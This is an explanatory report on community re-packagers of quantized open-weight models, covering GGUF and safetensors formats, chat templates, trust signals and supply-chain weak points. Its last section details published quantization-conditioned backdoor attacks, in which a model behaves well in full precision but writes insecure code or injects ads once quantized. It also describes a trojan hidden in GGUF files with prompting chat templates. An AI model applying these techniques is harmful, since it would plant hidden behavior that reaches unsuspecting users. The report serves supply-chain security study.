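# Community quantizers and format-conversion services as unaudited intermediaries in open model distribution

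## How quantized copies of open models are made and passed on

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine. The files that developers release are too big for most personal computers, though, so people who run models at home mostly download a smaller copy. Volunteers, companies and automated services make and share these copies, usually on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. A re-packager is a person, company or service that republishes someone else's model in another format or precision.

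Anyone who runs a quantized copy depends on the re-packager as well as the developer. Problems between the two could arise in the quantization arithmetic, the few file formats used, or the short chain of hand-overs.

### Why people shrink models, and what rounding loses

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB just to store them. Quantization rounds the weights to a small set of values so that each can be stored in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The developer's original 16- or 32-bit weights are called the full-precision model.

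Real files are a little larger than the simple sum. The figures below are for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and come from *quantize*, a guide to the quantization tool in llama.cpp, an open-source program that many people use to run language models on ordinary hardware.

| Type | Bits per weight | File size | Tokens generated per second |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| F16 (16-bit) | 16.0 | 16.1 GB | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB | 51 |
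| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 4.9 GB | 72 |
| Q2_K | 3.2 | 3.2 GB | 80 |

Q4_K_M is nominally a 4-bit type, but it keeps some layers at higher precision and stores a few extra bits with each block of weights to record how the tool rounded them. The Q4_K_M copy also runs more than twice as fast as the 16-bit file because the machine has fewer bytes to read for each token (a word or piece of a word). People outside data centers can try to run the largest models only if they are quantized, and even then Llama 3.1 405B needs 249 GB at Q4_K_M.

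Quantization reduces a model's accuracy. People usually measure the loss by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a 7-billion-weight model, the *GGUF quantization guide*, a blog post from 2026, lists a rise in perplexity of 0.0004 at Q8_0, about 0.05 at Q4_K_M and 0.87 at Q2_K, and describes Q4_K_M as the most popular default. Because these figures are averages over ordinary text, a change that shows up on only a few prompts would barely affect them.

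On a grid with a step of 0.1, the permitted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. Dividing the weight 0.26 by the step gives 2.6, which rounds to 3. The weight 0.34 gives 3.4, which also rounds to 3. The file stores the code 3 for each weight, and stores the step, which engineers call the scale, once for the whole block of weights. To run the model, the program multiplies each code by the scale and gets a dequantized value of 0.3 for both weights. Any other weight between 0.25 and 0.35 would also become 0.3.

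Anyone with the original model can compute the quantized copy, but nobody can recover the original from the copy, because an enormous number of different originals would produce the same one. Some of those originals may behave quite differently in full precision. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used this in an attack described in *Mind the Gap*. They adjusted a model's weights within ranges unlikely to alter the rounding, which changed the full-precision model's behavior but left the quantized copy largely the same. A good test result on the developer's full-precision model therefore does not show that the quantized copy behaves well.

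Practical methods place the grid more carefully than the example does. The simplest apply a fixed rule, such as setting the scale from the largest weight in the block. K-quants, the widely used GGUF types that include Q4_K_M, search for the scales that minimize the rounding error. Other methods also use sample text, called calibration data. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error that has built up on the sample. AWQ uses the sample to find the weights that multiply the strongest signals, then scales them up before rounding so that they lose less precision. The quantizer, the party that quantizes the model, chooses the method and the sample.

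### Which files can run code

The type of file decides whether merely opening a model can run a program on the user's machine. With pickle, Python's older format for saved objects, it can. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one after another while loading, and these can include importing a function and calling it. Whoever wrote the file can thus run commands of their choice before the model has produced a word. PyTorch, the software in which most researchers build models, long used pickle as its default for saving weights. Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and displays the functions that each one imports, with a warning that the scan is not foolproof. The format has not gone away: Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still describes its use as a pervasive security problem. (Trail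 of Bits is a security firm, and its scanner blocks every import that is not on a list of safe ones.)

Hugging Face built the safetensors format to fix this vulnerability. A safetensors file contains only a header followed by the raw numbers. The header is written in JSON, a plain data notation, and lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights). PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. By April 2026, safetensors was the default format on Hugging Face, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

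GPTQ and AWQ are quantization methods, though people often call them formats, and model names on Hugging Face encourage this. They produce a set of codes and scales, which re-packagers now usually save as safetensors. Loading a GPTQ or AWQ model can therefore run code if the model is saved as a pickle, but not if it is saved as safetensors.

GGUF is llama.cpp's single-file format for model weights and descriptive data. Loading a GGUF file does not run code from it the way loading a pickle does, although, as with any format, a bug in the loading program could give an attacker an opening. The file does usually contain one small program, the chat template, which the next part explains.

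"Safe to load" means only that opening the file is safe. A well-formed safetensors file can still contain a model that inserts security holes into the code it writes for its user.

### Inside a GGUF file

The GGUF specification comes from ggml, the project that maintains the library llama.cpp is built on. A file begins with a header containing four bytes that spell GGUF, a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata comes next, stored as key-value pairs. The tensor table follows, giving the name, dimensions, quantization type and position of every tensor. After a little padding come the weights, which make up nearly the whole file.

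Some of the metadata is technical, such as the model's architecture and the length of text it can handle. Other keys cover the file's origin, including the source repository, the parent model and its author, and the name of the person who quantized the file. These origin keys are optional, and a re-packager can type anything into them. The standard keys include no signature and no checksum of the original weights. Under the specification, the weights should be close or identical to the original and the metadata should record any deviation, but a program reading the file cannot tell whether the writer complied.

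Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that programs loading GGUF files read the byte ranges listed in the tensor table and ignore anything after the last tensor. An attacker can therefore append data to a file, and it will still load normally. The safetensors loader rejects a file unless its declared tensors fill it exactly.

The chat template is one of the metadata entries. Language models continue a sequence of tokens, so before each reply the template converts the conversation into the exact text that the model reads. The chat program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the model or the "system", which sets general directions. The template adds special markers to show where each speaker starts or stops, and usually ends with the marker that opens the model's turn. Without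 that last marker, the model may continue the user's message.

The markers must match those used in the model's training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models trained from the same base, Mistral-7B. One uses markers around each user message, and the other uses a speaker label before each message. Either would perform far worse with the wrong markers, so the template is distributed with the model. Safetensors models also have a template, in a separate file beside the weights.

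Templates are written in Jinja, a small language with conditions and loops, so besides inserting markers, a template can add sentences that the user never typed. It can also add them only when the conversation contains a certain phrase. Legitimate templates add text too. The prompt format on the card for bartowski's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*, a repackaged model from August 2026, opens with a system message that tells the model to think carefully and check its assumptions. Chat windows do not normally display this text. Düzgün notes that C++ programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine without Python, so the usual tricks for reaching the operating system through a template fail there. The template still controls every word that reaches the model in these programs.

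### From the developer to the user's screen

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, in a base version and an Instruct version for conversation. Visitors to Meta's repository, *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), must share their contact information before they can download anything, which may be one more reason to get the model elsewhere. The download consists of the weights in four safetensors files, a configuration file, the tokenizer files (which set how text is split into tokens) and the license.

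A re-packager first runs a conversion script from llama.cpp, which combines Meta's files into a single 16-bit GGUF file. The weights should keep the same or nearly the same values, but the script renames the tensors, may reorder the numbers inside some of them, and moves the tokenizer and chat template into the metadata. Because the bytes no longer match Meta's, a person who downloads the copy can't verify it directly with a checksum of Meta's files.

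Next the re-packager runs the quantization tool, which shrinks the model from 16.1 GB to 4.9 GB. Much of this step is left to the re-packager's judgment. The llama.cpp guide strongly recommends an importance matrix, a set of statistics that the tool uses to identify the weights that matter most, computed from sample text the re-packager chooses. For *Qwen3 8B GGUF*, the uploader used a mixture of English and Chinese with a lot of code, to preserve more of the model's Chinese and programming ability in the smallest files. Qwen, the model's Chinese developer, suggests using either an importance matrix or scales computed with AWQ if the plain result is too inaccurate. The re-packager can also use the tool to set the precision of individual tensors, overwrite any metadata entry and leave out whole layers. Two honest re-packagers can therefore easily publish different Q4_K_M files of the same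 model, so a mismatch does not prove that either one tampered with it.

The quantizer then uploads the files with a "model card" that describes them. A careful card, such as bartowski's for Qwen3.8, links to the original model and lists the llama.cpp release, the importance matrix and the prompt format. Readers have only the uploader's word for these details. Other accounts may then copy the upload. For example, lmstudio-community's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-GGUF* is labeled "Duplicated from" bartowski's repository, so people who download Llama there get a copy of bartowski's repackaged version.

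Some people skip the re-packager and use a conversion service, an automated tool that takes a model from a repository and returns or proposes a copy in another format. The llama.cpp guide recommends GGUF-my-repo, which runs on Hugging Face and needs no setup. It updates to the current llama.cpp code every six hours. Users of such a service have to trust its operator and the code it is running at the time, rather than a re-packager.

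In the last step of distribution, users can download quantized copies through programs such as LM Studio, a desktop application built on llama.cpp that can search for models on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio*, the program highlights the quantization that suits the user's hardware. LM Studio also has a model catalogue. In June 2025, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found that the catalogue entry for one Mistral model pointed to an lmstudio-community repository for the weights. A user who picks a model from such an entry gets a file from a re-packager they didn't choose.

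LM Studio describes quantized copies of models in two rather different ways. On its help page, *Download an LLM*, it says the various quantizations "are all copies of the same model", differing in fidelity. In the disclaimer on lmstudio-community's *gemma-3-4b-it-GGUF*, bartowski's quantized copy of a Google model, LM Studio declines to guarantee the accuracy or security of community models and adds that it "may not monitor or control" them. More users surely read the help page.

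Ollama, another popular program based on llama.cpp, can fetch any public GGUF repository on Hugging Face with one command. It takes the Q4_K_M file if there is one. The template Ollama uses may differ from the one in the GGUF file. By default, according to Hugging Face's guide to the program, Ollama uses the file's template only to select one from a list of common templates. The uploader can override that choice by putting a file named "template" in the repository, and can set a system prompt and sampling parameters (which govern how random the output is) in the same way.

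### Four ways the chain can fail

An honest re-packager can pass on a poisoned original. Egashira and colleagues assume that an attacker trains a model to behave well in full precision and badly once quantized, publishes the full-precision version and waits for someone else to quantize it. Because k-quants take some computing power to produce, a well-meaning third party commonly makes the quantized files, which brings out the hidden behavior. Every entry on that re-packager's card would be true, and checking who uploaded the file or whether anybody changed it afterwards would not reveal the attack.

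A re-packager can also alter the model on purpose, for example by retraining the weights before quantizing them, editing the chat template or hiding data at the end of the file. Quantization makes changes to the weights harder to notice, because users expect a quantized copy's weights to differ from the original's. Düzgün describes a real case in which an uploader published two GGUF models with a Windows trojan hidden after the last tensor. The uploader only later rewrote the chat templates to make the model prompt users to run the command that unpacks the trojan, so a check of the templates as first uploaded would not have found the request.

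An attacker may instead take over a conversion service. A service that turns pickle files into a safer format may have to load the dangerous file to convert it. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the safetensors library, found that the utility for converting PyTorch files was open to arbitrary code execution. The security company HiddenLayer later targeted the bot that converts models on Hugging Face to safetensors and offers the result to their owners as a proposed change. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer's researchers built a malicious PyTorch model that let them impersonate the bot and send such proposals. A hijacked bot reaches the repositories of developers who trust it, whereas a dishonest re-packager reaches only the people who download from that one account.

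The last possibility is an honest mistake. A re-packager may attach the wrong chat template, or quantize a file that has already been quantized, which can severely reduce quality, according to a warning in llama.cpp. The software may also not fully support a new model yet. Within days of Llama 3.1's release, a re-packager had to add corrected GGUF files so that users could use the full 128,000-token context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Such errors are hard to notice because the model still loads and answers, only somewhat worse than its reputation suggests. Users expect a smaller file to lose some quality, so they have little reason to suspect the re-packager.

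## Who republishes quantized models and why users trust them

In 2023, people usually found quantized language models through one Hugging Face account, Tom Jobbins's TheBloke. maddes8cht, a smaller quantizer who blogged about the account, called it the community's unofficial first stop and attributed its success to fast, reliable uploads of new models, good documentation, and the availability of every quantization variant for each model. These qualities make an account convenient, but they are little evidence of whether its files match the developers' originals.

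Demand for the uploads grew faster than Jobbins (TheBloke) could meet it. After Meta released Llama 2, Jobbins concentrated on Llama models, and requests for specific models took longer. maddes8cht preferred models with freer licenses, such as Falcon, and started quantizing those, which was tedious on limited equipment. Anyone with a computer and an account could repackage models this way without approval, and still can.

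Jobbins seems to have stopped uploading models in early 2024. The newest repositories Hugging Face lists for his account, TheBloke, date from January 31 of that year. The account remains online, and one of its last GGUF repositories still gets more than a thousand downloads a month.

### Who runs the main accounts

The best-known individual quantizer is probably bartowski, whose Hugging Face profile had 8,204 followers in 2025. The profile lists two jobs: research engineer at the AI company Arcee and "official model curator" for LM Studio. The curator role dates from the launch of LM Studio's Community Models page, when LM Studio announced that bartowski would help choose notable new models so that GGUF files would be available as soon as possible. The card for bartowski's *Qwen_Qwen3-32B-GGUF* thanks LM Studio for sponsoring the work and links to a donation page. LM Studio users find many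 of their models through the company's lmstudio-community account, which therefore relies on a quantizer whom the company sponsors, an arrangement both parties disclose.

mradermacher is a volunteer operation. In *Info*, a discussion opened by sin2piusc around January 2025, a visitor could not believe that anybody would publish 5,401 models without being paid. mradermacher answered that the service was essentially free, that most of the models were not requests, and that "somebody has to make ggufs". Another participant confirmed that mradermacher did the work unpaid in spare time, and said they were lending some of their own hardware for it. The account now describes itself as a team. One member, nicoboss, has a separate Hugging Face account for "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests.

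Unsloth is a company that makes software for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It publishes its own "dynamic" GGUF files along with 4-bit and 16-bit versions in other formats. It suggests running the GGUF files in Ollama, llama.cpp or its own program, Unsloth Studio.

The project behind llama.cpp runs the ggml-org account, which publishes a much smaller selection. Localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* compared 27 files from bartowski, 21 from Unsloth, three from lmstudio-community and two from ggml-org, all copies of the same Google model.

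Three of these accounts are directly tied to a program that runs their files. This gives them a reason to care about quality, since a bad file makes the program look bad. It also means that a user who relies on the program's recommendation is not getting an independent opinion of the re-packager.

### How many copies there are, and how few accounts supply them

In 2025, Egashira and colleagues reported over 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face. In November 2026, there were 226,310 GGUF repositories. The two figures are not quite comparable, because GGUF files also come in types other than k-quants, and one repository can hold many files. For example, bartowski's Qwen3-32B repository has 27 versions of the model, from 9 GB to 66 GB.

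Quantized models are hard to count exactly because, as *Learning From the Best* (2026) explains, Hugging Face has no single field that marks them. Researchers have to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf", "gptq" and "4bit", and exclude models labeled "unquantized". Their counts depend on how uploaders label their models.

Among the most-downloaded models, quantized ones accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025 (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025). *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the paper that reports these figures, analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face, and it used internal logs in which each user counts at most once a day per model.

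Longpre and colleagues also looked at downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. lmstudio-community, which mostly repackages other developers' work, had 16.4% of these downloads, more than any other account on Hugging Face. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, came second with 9.6%. Together with two other repackaging groups, comfy (mainly image and video models) and mlx-community (models converted for Apple's chips), lmstudio-community accounted for over 22%. LM Studio's search and catalogue direct people to lmstudio-community, so much of its share probably reflects the program's defaults rather than a decision by each user to trust the account.

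Models derived from an open release can get more downloads than the originals within days. Hugging Face user fdaudens counted downloads for the first week after DeepSeek released its R1 models. The eight originals had 540,000, while the more than 550 models that other people had derived from them had 2.5 million. The derived models included fine-tuned versions as well as quantized ones, but the most popular was a GGUF repository by bartowski.

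*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, warns that bots, automated tests and repeated downloads inflate raw download counts, especially for small models. The counts can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and then serves it to thousands of people counts as a single download. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from Ollama's own library. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet-wide measurement that found 155,423 publicly reachable machines running Ollama.

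The supply looks less concentrated when counted by repository. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. Two held no GGUF weights, and the other 198 came from 61 publishers. No account dominates by that count, although it doesn't show how unevenly downloads are distributed among the publishers.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed picture of individual re-packagers, though only for models whose safety training someone has deliberately removed. It covers 3,471 such models and 8,164 compressed copies of them. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. mradermacher alone made 36%, using a semi-automated process and a public request page with about 3,000 discussions. Triangle104 made 11%, and RichardErkhov, a student who has published more than 26,000 models of all kinds, made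 4%. These shares are approximate because 10a Labs sorted the repositories with a language model and did not check its accuracy by hand. They also don't apply to ordinary models, where companies such as Unsloth and LM Studio make a much larger share of the copies.

### What a user sees before downloading

Bartowski's page for Qwen3-32B is fairly typical of a good quantized model page. It shows the account name, 8,500 downloads in the previous month, and a "model tree" that lists Qwen's original as the base model. Like bartowski's Qwen3.8 card, it names the llama.cpp release and the calibration text. Most of the rest is a list of files with short verdicts such as "good quality" or "not recommended".

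| What the user sees | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account name | The uploader's choice | Who the uploader is, and who controls the account now |
| Monthly downloads | Hugging Face's count | How many people use the file, and how well it works |
| Base model | The uploader's README | Whether the weights really come from that model |
| Tool release and calibration text | The uploader's README, if anywhere | Whether the uploader really used them |
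| "Verified" and "Safe" labels | Hugging Face | Whether the model behaves like the original |

The base model shown on Hugging Face starts as a line that the uploader types, though it looks like something Hugging Face has established. For example, mradermacher's README for a copy of DeepSeek-V3 opens with settings that include "base_model" and "quantized_by". An uploader could put any model's name in the "base_model" field, as with the origin keys in a GGUF file, and Liu and Tsai note that generally no cryptographic link ties the copy to the developer's signed weights.

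The labels are also easy to misread. In the file listing for legraphista's *K2-IMat-GGUF*, the file containing the calibration text has "verified" beside its upload's identifier and "Safe" beside the file, with no explanation of either. A newcomer could reasonably take these labels as a judgment on the model, even though calibration text has no behavior to verify.

Model cards generally give less detail than bartowski's example suggests. Liu and Tsai searched all 198 cards and found that only 19 named the llama.cpp release used for quantization, 18 of which followed the standard templates of two publishers. None named the compiler or the type of processor. These omissions matter because both can slightly alter the file even when the quantizer is honest. However, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of the 198 repositories, so outsiders at least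 have something to compare most popular files against.

Users get little evidence that a file works. The *GGUF quantization guide* recommends bartowski and Unsloth as curators of "tested" files, but Patodiya found no documented functional test at any registry examined.

Most research on how people choose models concerns which model to use rather than whose copy of it to download. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) reviews studies of Hugging Face, including a proposed workflow for deciding which pretrained model to reuse and an analysis of forum discussions that found 17 kinds of difficulty with reuse. A user who has settled on Qwen3-32B still has to decide whose copy to download, and the best evidence about that decision is what quantizers and users happen to write and what researchers do themselves. For example, *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in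 HAProxy* (2026) lists among the models tested 12 GGUF files from Unsloth and three from IBM, which developed those three models. All 15 are 16-bit files, so the researchers relied on Unsloth's conversion even where they didn't need its quantization, though they recorded the exact version of each repository.

### Reasons to trust an established re-packager

A re-packager with thousands of public files has a reputation to lose, usually earned by doing routine work well. Some also maintain old files. When a change to llama.cpp stopped older copies of Mistral's Mixtral models from loading, bartowski warned users in *Old mixtral model quants may be broken!* (2024) and offered to remake any that they reported. An impostor who wanted only to spread one bad file would have little reason to do this work. A patient attacker might do it, because years of honest uploads would make users more likely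 to trust a malicious one.

Many users also examine the files. localbench ran 53 copies of Gemma 4 31B on about 250,000 tokens of text and measured how far each copy's predictions strayed from those of the 16-bit model. At Q8_0, the four uploaders' results were identical. At lower precisions, the best file at each size came from either Unsloth or bartowski, and localbench advised readers to avoid the other two accounts. The reference was Unsloth's 16-bit file rather than Google's release. But if Unsloth had altered the model, the other uploaders' copies should have scored differently, unless they had started from the same altered file. Agreement between uploaders who work separately is therefore decent evidence that none of them made large changes to the weights.

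Patodiya had 22 popular community files on Hugging Face write short programs to test whether they worked at all, and 20 performed about as they should. The sample was small and chosen for popularity, so it gives no reason to expect the same from obscure accounts.

Third, some quantizers publish how they made their files. The uploader of *Spark-X2.5-4B GGUF*, an experimental release, gives the exact revision of the source model, the exact version of llama.cpp, and a SHA-256 hash (a fingerprint of the file's contents) for each download. The hash shows only that a user received the file the uploader meant to publish. The other two details are more valuable because they let a skeptic try to repeat the quantization, which could reveal that a file doesn't match its model card. Liu and Tsai repeated the process for several of bartowski's models and obtained identical weights for most of the files,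 but only after working out settings that the cards omit.

This is reasonable evidence that the major re-packagers are honest and fairly competent, but much weaker evidence that their files contain no hidden behavior. Users notice when a model won't load or writes gibberish, but both they and an honest quantizer can miss misbehavior that only a few prompts trigger.

### Where reputation runs out

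Even obvious faults can stay in circulation after someone finds them if nobody replaces the files. In 2024 the llama.cpp maintainers discovered that many existing GGUF files lacked a setting that controls how the program splits text, and that the default it used instead was nearly always wrong. Users of Ollama's library reported affected models, but two years later Patodiya found that 26 of the 305 library files examined still lacked the setting. Fourteen of them worked anyway. The other 12, all copies of one small DeepSeek coding model, did badly at every precision, although Patodiya could not establish that the missing setting was the cause.

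If an account is abandoned, there may be nobody to remake its files. bartowski could offer to remake the Mixtral files because bartowski was still active. TheBloke's files will stay as they were in January 2024 unless Jobbins returns, and people continue to download them. Other quantizers also still treat the account as an authority. mradermacher's card for DeepSeek-V3, a model released almost a year after TheBloke's last uploads, refers confused readers to one of TheBloke's READMEs for instructions.

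A dormant account is also attractive to steal, because it keeps its followers and old links while its owner may no longer be watching. Someone who obtained the password could replace a popular file, and the account name, download count and declared base model would look the same as before. This could also happen to an active account, but the owner would probably notice sooner. Users who download from a team such as mradermacher's, which has used hardware lent by a supporter, rely on the security of more than one person's machines.

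Accounts can also disappear. Triangle104's profile and models were gone from Hugging Face by the time 10a Labs published its study, so users can no longer look up where one of the account's 936 uncensored copies came from. According to 10a Labs, further copies remain elsewhere. Copies would also remain if a developer withdrew a model after finding something wrong with it.

A deleted name would create a different danger if someone else could register it. Download commands usually identify a repository by its account and model names, so an old command or tutorial could fetch the newcomer's files without warning. Users can guard against this, and against a stolen account, by specifying the exact version of a repository, as the HAProxy researchers did in their list. A new owner can add files but can't change what an existing version identifier refers to. Specifying a version is useful only if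 the original file was sound.

### NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face

If the re-packagers offer no guarantee, users might hope that the hosting site, Hugging Face, does. On September 3, 2026, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the sale was expected to close in the first half of 2027. On that timetable, the sale has not yet closed and Hugging Face is still a separate company.

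In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that Hugging Face will remain open to models from every developer and will not require anyone to use NVIDIA's hardware. This is the important part for re-packagers, who depend on free choice of models and formats. Huang also writes that NVIDIA can help improve "platform reliability, safety, model evaluation", among other things, but does not explain how. The announcement does not mention quantized copies or address who is responsible for the more than 3 million models on the site. NVIDIA has published over 500 of those models, so after the purchase it would own both the site where volunteers post their copies and some of the originals they work from.

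## Experiments in which an honest GGUF quantizer activates hidden behaviour

A re-packager can do every step correctly and still publish a harmful file. Egashira and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a model that wrote almost entirely secure code in full precision and mostly insecure code after ordinary GGUF quantization. Nobody had tampered with the quantization tool or the file it produced.

### An attack that needs no dishonest re-packager

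In these experiments, the attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it at full precision and leaves someone else to quantize it. The published model does about as well as the original on standard benchmarks, and sometimes better, so people have a reason to want it. Researchers call this a quantization-conditioned attack, meaning that quantization triggers it.

The attacker can read the tool's source code but can't change it or control which GGUF type a user picks. An attack that works on many types at once is therefore more useful than one that works on a single type.

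The attacker must control the original model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), a later paper on a related attack, notes that such attacks assume the attacker controls either the full weights or the quantization process. A correctly made copy of Meta's own Llama release would carry such an attack only if Meta had planted it. Fine-tuned models from unfamiliar accounts, which volunteers convert in large numbers, are more likely to carry one. An attacker could ask for a conversion on mradermacher's request page.

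### The 2024 attack on simpler formats

The method began with formats that are easier to analyze than GGUF. In 2024, Egashira, Vero and colleagues attacked LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, adapting a technique that Ma and colleagues had used on small image classifiers. These formats need so little computation that users often download a full-precision model and quantize it on their own machines.

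All three formats divide the weights into blocks and set each block's scale from the weight with the largest absolute value. The program divides every weight in the block by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest value on a fixed list, which is the only difference between the formats. Since the program doesn't search for a better scale, an attacker can calculate exactly how far each weight can move before it rounds to a different value.

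The attack has three stages. The attacker first trains the model to misbehave, including ordinary examples to keep it useful. After this stage, the model misbehaves both in full precision and when quantized.

The attacker then quantizes the model and works out a permitted range for each weight, extending from its quantized value halfway to the next value on either side. With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3 and may move anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35. The largest weight in each block must stay fixed, because moving it would change the scale and therefore every other range in the block.

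Finally, the attacker trains the bad behavior out of the full-precision model using examples of good behavior. Whenever a training step pushes a weight outside its range, the training program moves it back to the nearest edge, a procedure called projected gradient descent. Each weight keeps the same quantized code, so the model still quantizes to the same malicious copy. The attacker then publishes the full-precision model, which now behaves well.

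The ranges are not guaranteed to leave enough room to remove the behavior, so Egashira and colleagues tested this on models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Their version of StarCoder-3b, a programming model, wrote secure code 82.6% of the time in full precision, compared with 70.5% for the original, but 2.8% of the time when quantized with LLM.int8(). They also trained Google's Gemma-2b to mention McDonald's, which it did in 0.13% of its full-precision answers and up to 74.7% of its quantized ones.

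The limits on the weights were essential. When the researchers repeated the last stage on StarCoder-1b without them, the gap between the full-precision and quantized versions disappeared. Wider limits also seemed to help. Microsoft's Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, so its limits were nearly twice as wide. Its largest gap in code security was 80 percentage points, compared with 56 for StarCoder-1b.

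The 2024 experiments left out formats that search for their scales because those would have needed a different technique. They also left out models as large as 70 billion weights because the researchers lacked the computing power to attack them.

### How k-quants choose their scales

K-quants do search for their scales. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how llama.cpp's formats grew out of code changes and online discussion rather than formal papers, and *Llamas on the Web* (2026) adds that nobody explicitly laid out the design decisions behind k-quants. Egashira and colleagues therefore wrote out the algorithm from the source code, and they believe theirs is the first formal description.

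The tool works on 256 weights at a time, a group called a superblock. In Q4_K, the routine that handles most layers of a Q4_K_M file, a superblock has eight subblocks of 32 weights. The tool then does the following:

1. It gives each weight an importance that grows with the weight's size, so that errors in large weights count for more.
2. For each subblock, it takes a starting scale and minimum from the largest and smallest weights. A 4-bit code can be any whole number from 0 to 15, and its dequantized value is code × scale + minimum.
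3. It tries 21 slightly different scales. For each one, it rounds the weights to codes and then calculates, by weighted regression, the scale and minimum that best fit those codes. It keeps the pair with the smallest total error.
4. It rounds the eight scales to 6-bit codes, which share one multiplier across the superblock, and does the same with the eight minimums.
5. It rounds all 256 weights again, using the rounded scales and minimums.

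The error in the third step is the sum, over the 32 weights, of

importance × (weight − (code × scale + minimum))².

According to Modular's *block_Q4_K*, a documentation page for the Mojo programming language, a file stores 128 bytes of weight codes, 12 bytes of rounded scales and minimums, and two 16-bit shared multipliers for each superblock. That makes 144 bytes for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight.

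Q5_K has the same layout with 5-bit codes. Q2_K, Q3_K and Q6_K use sixteen subblocks of 16 weights, and Q3_K and Q6_K have no minimums. The S, M or L at the end of a type's name indicates how many layers get a more precise routine than the rest. A file of any k-quant type therefore mixes these five routines.

### Why an attacker cannot calculate exact limits

In the simpler formats, the attacker can preserve a block's scale by leaving one weight unchanged. A k-quant scale is instead fitted by regression on every weight in the subblock. Changing any weight may shift the scale slightly or make the quantizer choose a different trial scale, either of which would alter the permitted range of all the other weights. To guarantee the same scale, the attacker would have to freeze the whole subblock, and then could not train the bad behavior out.

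Egashira and colleagues tried the older approach on Qwen2.5-1.5B anyway, using the ranges that would apply if k-quants rounded in the simple way. The brand name appeared in 0.1% of answers from both the full-precision model and the Q6_K copy, so the training had removed the behavior from both. With their new method, it appeared in 0.2% of the full-precision model's answers and 50.1% of the Q6_K copy's.

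### Error-based intervals

The new method does not guarantee that the altered weights will quantize to the same values as before. The attacker quantizes the malicious model, looks up each weight's dequantized value, and lets the weight move only between its current value and the dequantized one. A weight of 0.34 whose dequantized value is 0.30 may take any value from 0.30 to 0.34. Egashira and colleagues call this range an error-based interval, because its width is the rounding error. Any move within it brings the weight closer to its dequantized value, which makes the tool less likely to choose a different one.

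The tool may do so all the same. Suppose that weights of −1 and 1 share a dequantized value of 0, and that training moves them to −0.2 and 0.4. Both are now closer to 0, but their average is 0.1, and a tool that minimizes squared error would switch to that. (The example is adapted from one by Egashira and colleagues.)

To make such shifts rarer, the attacker freezes the subblocks that determine the superblock's shared multipliers. The attacker also freezes the largest and smallest weights in every other subblock, since the tool starts its search from them. Between 76% and 82% of the weights can still change, depending on the routine.

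The researchers randomly moved the weights of Llama 3.1 8B within their intervals and quantized the model again. This changed the dequantized values of 12.1% of weights under Q4_K and 1.7% under Q6_K. The attacker therefore keeps most of the malicious copy, whereas the 2024 method preserved it exactly.

The error-based intervals leave less room for removing the bad behavior. On LLM.int8() and NF4, where the exact ranges are known, the intervals were only about a quarter to a third as wide as those ranges, but still wide enough to make the full-precision model at least as secure as the original.

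Working out the intervals for Qwen2.5-3B took about a minute on one data-center GPU, and the researchers have published their code. Most of the effort in the attack goes into fine-tuning the model twice.

### Attacking several types at once

Quantizers usually upload a model in many types, so an attacker would like all of them to misbehave. Each weight must then stay within its interval for every type. If one type dequantizes the weight 0.34 to 0.30 and another to 0.36, the two intervals run from 0.30 to 0.34 and from 0.34 to 0.36. They meet only at 0.34, so the weight can't change. When Egashira and colleagues combined all five routines for Llama 3.1 8B, only 4.2% of the weights could still change.

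They solved this by widening the intervals. A weight very near its dequantized value has a tiny error-based interval, but it can probably move some distance in either direction without changing its code. The researchers used the largest rounding error in the subblock as a guide to how far it can move.

Suppose this largest error is 0.05 for both types. The interval from 0.30 to 0.34 is 0.04 wide, so it grows to 0.05 and ends at 0.35. The interval from 0.34 to 0.36 is 0.02 wide, less than half of 0.05, so the method replaces it with one that extends 0.025 on each side of the weight, from 0.315 to 0.365. The weight can now move between 0.315 and 0.35, where the two new intervals overlap.

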